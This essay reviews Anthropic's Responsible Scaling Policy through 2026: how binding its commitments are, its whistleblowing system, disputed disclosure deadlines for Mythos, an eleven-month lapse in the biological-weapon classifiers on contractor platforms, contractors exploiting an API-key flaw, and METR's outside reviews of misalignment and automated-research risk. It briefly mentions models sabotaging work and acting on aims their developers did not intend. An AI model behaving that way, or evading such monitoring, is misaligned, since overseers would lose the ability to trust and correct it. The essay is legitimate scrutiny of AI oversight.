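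Habryka objected to what Anthropic's staff had told people about the RSP. He wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. He quoted an old exchange in which someone said the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read it. Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had been explaining what the policy's conditions were, and had not claimed that they would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it is committed to never sharing private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

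Karnofsky is right about the policy's text. Every later version kept the power to amend that v1.0 had given the board. A footnote in v2.2 said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival raced ahead without them, and the company dropped its promise to pause before that had happened. But the footnote gave this as an example and did not rule out other reasons for a change. The equivalent clause in v1.0 was much narrower and applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

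The critics have the better case about how the company described the policy. "A public commitment not to train or deploy" is a strong phrase for something the board can amend. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Drake Thomas, another employee, went further in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted. He wrote that much of the v1.0 text and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He thought this showed poor judgement, including his own.

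A promise can still commit a company to something even if the company can change it. Anthropic could also change its ASL-3 promise, and it narrowed that promise and then largely carried it out. Revising the policy could also take effort. Karnofsky began pushing in February 2025 for what became v3.0, and needed a year to get it through. Smaller changes could be quicker, and v2.2 came only six weeks after v2.1. A changeable promise puts pressure on a company as long as its leaders still think the promise is sensible and not too burdensome. If they change their minds, it gives outsiders little of the protection they would then want.

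Even Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, as long as people held the company accountable for breaking its word. Williams and Freund also preferred an open revision to a promise the company wouldn't keep, although they worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Changing the rule in February 2026 was better than changing it on the day a model crossed the threshold, but Anthropic ended the promise without ever having kept it when doing so would have hurt the company.

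### Who was checking

If Anthropic can change its rules, it matters more that someone checks whether it follows the current ones. In December 2025, Anthropic made part of its internal whistleblowing system public, about nineteen months after Stein-Perlman had asked for details. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, described the document in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). It counted Anthropic as the second major AI company to publish one, after OpenAI.

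Employees can report a suspected breach of the RSP anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about the officer go to the president, Daniela Amodei. Version 2.2 required that such reports be able to reach at least one board member. Amodei sat on the board, so the arrangement met the requirement, but it meant that one senior executive received complaints about another.

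The published policy covered only the RSP, and Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. It promised to monitor how well the system worked, with internal and external reviews. AIWI welcomed this but noted that Anthropic hadn't said what it would measure. AIWI also wanted the company to publish figures on how people use the channel, such as the number of reports and how many are anonymous. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether anyone trusts the rules.

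The other check is the procedural compliance review, which v2.0 introduced and which an outside party was to conduct roughly once a year. The first was due around October 2025. AIWI mentions that Anthropic had informally shared information about its reporting channel in an "RSP review with METR", but gives no date, scope or findings. No report of such a review appears to have been published. METR did examine Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would commit sabotage, but that is a separate question from whether the company followed its procedures.

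The policy requires Anthropic to commission the review but not to publish it, so Anthropic may have met the deadline even though no report has been published.

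## April to November 2026: disputed deadlines, a safeguard gap and outside reviews

After v3.0 dropped the general promise to pause, most of Anthropic's remaining obligations to the public were to disclose information. It had to publish regular Risk Reports and promptly explain any new model that changed the reports' conclusions. The first dispute over whether it did so on time concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but offered only to selected organisations.

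### Mythos and two publication deadlines

Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, the day v3.0 took effect. Some outside companies got access several weeks before the announcement. On 7 April, 42 days after the internal deployment, Anthropic published a system card (a document describing a model's tests) and a separate analysis of misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend.

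Two rules in v3.0 could have required Anthropic to publish something sooner. When it publicly deployed a model that it judged significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the report's analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it had to do the same within 30 days of determining that the model posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

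A LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that the company probably broke the rule on public deployment. The Mythos system card cites that rule and describes the model as significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the February Risk Report. Yet on 7 April Mythos was available only to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other selected organisations that look after critical software. Many of the partners had already been using it for weeks. If sharing a model with such a group counts as public deployment, Anthropic published the required risk discussion weeks late.

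One commenter under the post suggested a simpler reading, that a model is publicly deployed when a member of the general public can use it. On that reading, Anthropic had no obligation under this rule, and the passage in the system card may have been left over from an earlier card or from a plan for a general release. Others replied that Anthropic's own text suggested otherwise. The post's author added that, on the simpler reading, the policy has no category for a model that outside firms can use but the public can't. Another commenter had lost patience with Anthropic for falling back on narrow readings whenever people held it to broader ones.

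"Public" normally means open to anyone, which supports Anthropic's position. But a company that cites a rule when it publishes something can't easily say afterwards that the rule didn't apply. For now, the breach is plausible but unproven. The discussion contains no reply from Anthropic, which could clear this up by saying which release it had in mind.

It is even less clear whether Anthropic broke the 30-day rule. If it determined on the first day that Mythos posed significant extra risk, its discussion was due in late March and came nearly two weeks late. If it decided this after 8 March, or never did, it missed no deadline. Anthropic rated the overall misalignment risk from Mythos "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not count as a significant increase. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6 and got the answer that there was a strong case that the rule applied,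 but considered this answer overconfident and called the question unclear. The rule also automatically covered any model deployed for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic wrote that it used Mythos extensively as an autonomous agent, which is close to that description but does not clearly match it.

The loose wording matters more than the two weeks. Version 3.0 set no deadline for the determination itself, so if Anthropic is slow to notice a danger, it also has longer to publish. Anthropic conceded that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first chose to deploy Mythos internally.

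Anthropic revised both rules in v3.3, which took effect on 26 May. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company compares a model with every model whose risks it has analysed in public, including in a system card. The rule for internal models now covers only misalignment and automated research, so a model that raised only the risk of biological weapons would not trigger it. Anthropic still doesn't define public deployment or say how soon after an internal deployment it must make its determination, so the same argument could happen again.

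### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

Anthropic has kept to the three-to-six-month timetable for Risk Reports. It published the first on 24 February and the second on 14 August, 171 days later. Version 3.4 allows a report to describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes them as of 15 July, exactly 30 days before. Anthropic introduced this allowance on 8 July, a week before that date, so that its staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice.

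The report's most serious disclosure is the safeguard gap that Constantin described. Until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for training. These classifiers were the main safeguard Anthropic had added when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The great majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

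The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking and logging, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations would have seen these conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, often without screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The company thought that someone seeking a weapon could probably have been hired, for instance as a red-teamer paid to try to make the model misbehave.

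Anthropic later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

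This is fairly reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming, where Anthropic itself thought an attacker might have found work. If five of the 378 transcripts had come from people who really wanted a weapon, a random sample of 30 would miss all five about two times in three. The search also depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised dangerous requests.

According to Constantin, Anthropic discusses the gap as a question of risk, not of whether it broke the RSP. Whether it did can be checked against the policy's ASL-3 deployment standard. Since v2.0, that standard had required systems open to general users to withstand intensive red-teaming. For internal use, safety testing and access for "sufficiently trusted users", it required a combination of access controls and monitoring instead. The contractor platforms fit best in this second, more lenient group, but they still seem to have fallen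 short, because many vendors' screening was too weak to show that the contractors deserved trust and the faulty setting had switched off the monitoring.

Nobody was monitoring the transcripts at the time, though Anthropic could reply that they still existed, since it was able to search them later. Version 2.2 was in force for about nine of the eleven months, so this looks like the clearest case of Anthropic failing to keep a safeguard its policy required, even though no harm is known to have followed. The lapse was apparently an accident, and the company had built the classifiers and run them on its main products.

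The last weeks of the gap fell under v3.0, which requires Anthropic either to follow the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing a lot that it did not have to. That praise is too generous for this item, because the policy requires Anthropic to report this sort of departure. The company has more freedom over reports of noncompliance from its own staff. In 2024 it had promised to release information about them periodically, but v3.4 provides only that it "may" give public notice of a substantiated report involving a material safety risk.

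The February Risk Report had not considered the human-feedback platforms, and Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low" instead of "very low". It also sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That is a sensible inference, because the company had missed this gap for eleven months, including while writing a report on its own safeguards.

In April, an outside tip had already led Anthropic to discover a related problem. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

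The August report also discusses the policy's higher weapons threshold, which concerns help in developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Before v3.3, this threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to Constantin, Anthropic reported that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic said the change tracks the threat more closely, and helping a team of scientists does differ from replacing a specialist the team lacks. Still, Anthropic again raised a threshold at about the time its models were reaching it.

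### METR's reviews and their terms

Outside review could have caught some of this, but v3.0 required it only in narrow circumstances. In v3.2, which took effect on 29 April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review of any Risk Report. The Trust had not requested one by mid-August. Anthropic voluntarily invited METR to examine parts of both reports.

In the section of the February report that METR read, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and answer options that were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's larger objection was that the argument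 left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

Anthropic did not miss a deadline or skip a step here. But v3.0 replaced fixed tests and safeguards with arguments about risk, so a badly supported argument is now one of the main ways Anthropic can fall short of the policy's purpose.

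Working for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. By their account, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. A review on these terms would still not satisfy the policy where outside review is compulsory, because reviewers must then be free to publish anything that isn't confidential.

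The terms were better in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR described its access to Anthropic's research data as unprecedented. The company provided figures on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and let METR interview staff. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

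METR is not fully independent of Anthropic. It helped invent RSPs, and it has worked with Anthropic and several of its rivals, which also give METR access to their models and tokens to run them. An organisation that needs continued access has a reason to soften its criticism. Version 3.4 addresses a similar worry by advising against compulsory reviewers whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR has, however, published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. But because so much of the evidence is redacted, readers of the November assessment mostly have to trust METR's judgement, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

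### The automated-research threshold

The November work matters to the RSP because of the policy's threshold for automating AI research. In v3.4, Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses this threshold. Either models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could dramatically accelerate progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

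Doubling the rate of progress can require algorithms to improve at triple their usual rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years' progress happens in one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would normally take three years.

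Researchers would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. On that simple model, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about nine times the labour. Anthropic staff have informally estimated that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which is consistent with the threshold having been crossed, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

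Anthropic has changed this threshold twice since February. It described the first revision, in v3.1, as mostly a clarification. The second, in v3.4, made the threshold harder to reach by specifying that it isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

In the August report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found that the report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

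In its companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. It judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version that the threshold had already been crossed.

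Whether the models had crossed that threshold by July matters because the policy made outside review of the August report compulsory if the report was heavily redacted and Anthropic concluded that a model was highly capable. Anthropic had asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review a draft, and published the model's criticism that the company had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment. That suggests the redactions may have been heavy enough to meet the first condition. The second was not met, because Anthropic had concluded that its models were not highly capable. METR disagreed, but that doesn't make this a breach, because the policy relies on Anthropic's own judgement of its models.

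Anthropic changed its position within days. In a securities filing in early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it counts expected as well as observed progress.

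Under v3.4, which Cotra still described as the latest version on 6 November, meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The next Risk Report is due by 14 February 2027. If it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly unredacted copy within a week of the board and the Trust receiving theirs. The Trust must approve the reviewer, and Anthropic must ask for public comments within 30 days. At this level, Anthropic also plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search those logs for signs of sabotage by people or models. It must disclose in the report any goals it failed to meet in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Earlier roadmaps stay online, so readers can check whether Anthropic has quietly lowered a goal.

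Meeting the threshold could also trigger the two remaining promises to delay, depending on how far ahead Anthropic is and how well its rivals contain the risk. But it's unclear which models count, because the policy applies the label "highly capable" to individual models, while Anthropic's announcement is based on its rate of progress and on models it hasn't yet built. Anthropic could therefore argue that none of its current models qualifies, and that compulsory outside review can wait for the next one. The promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead is broader, since it also covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop".
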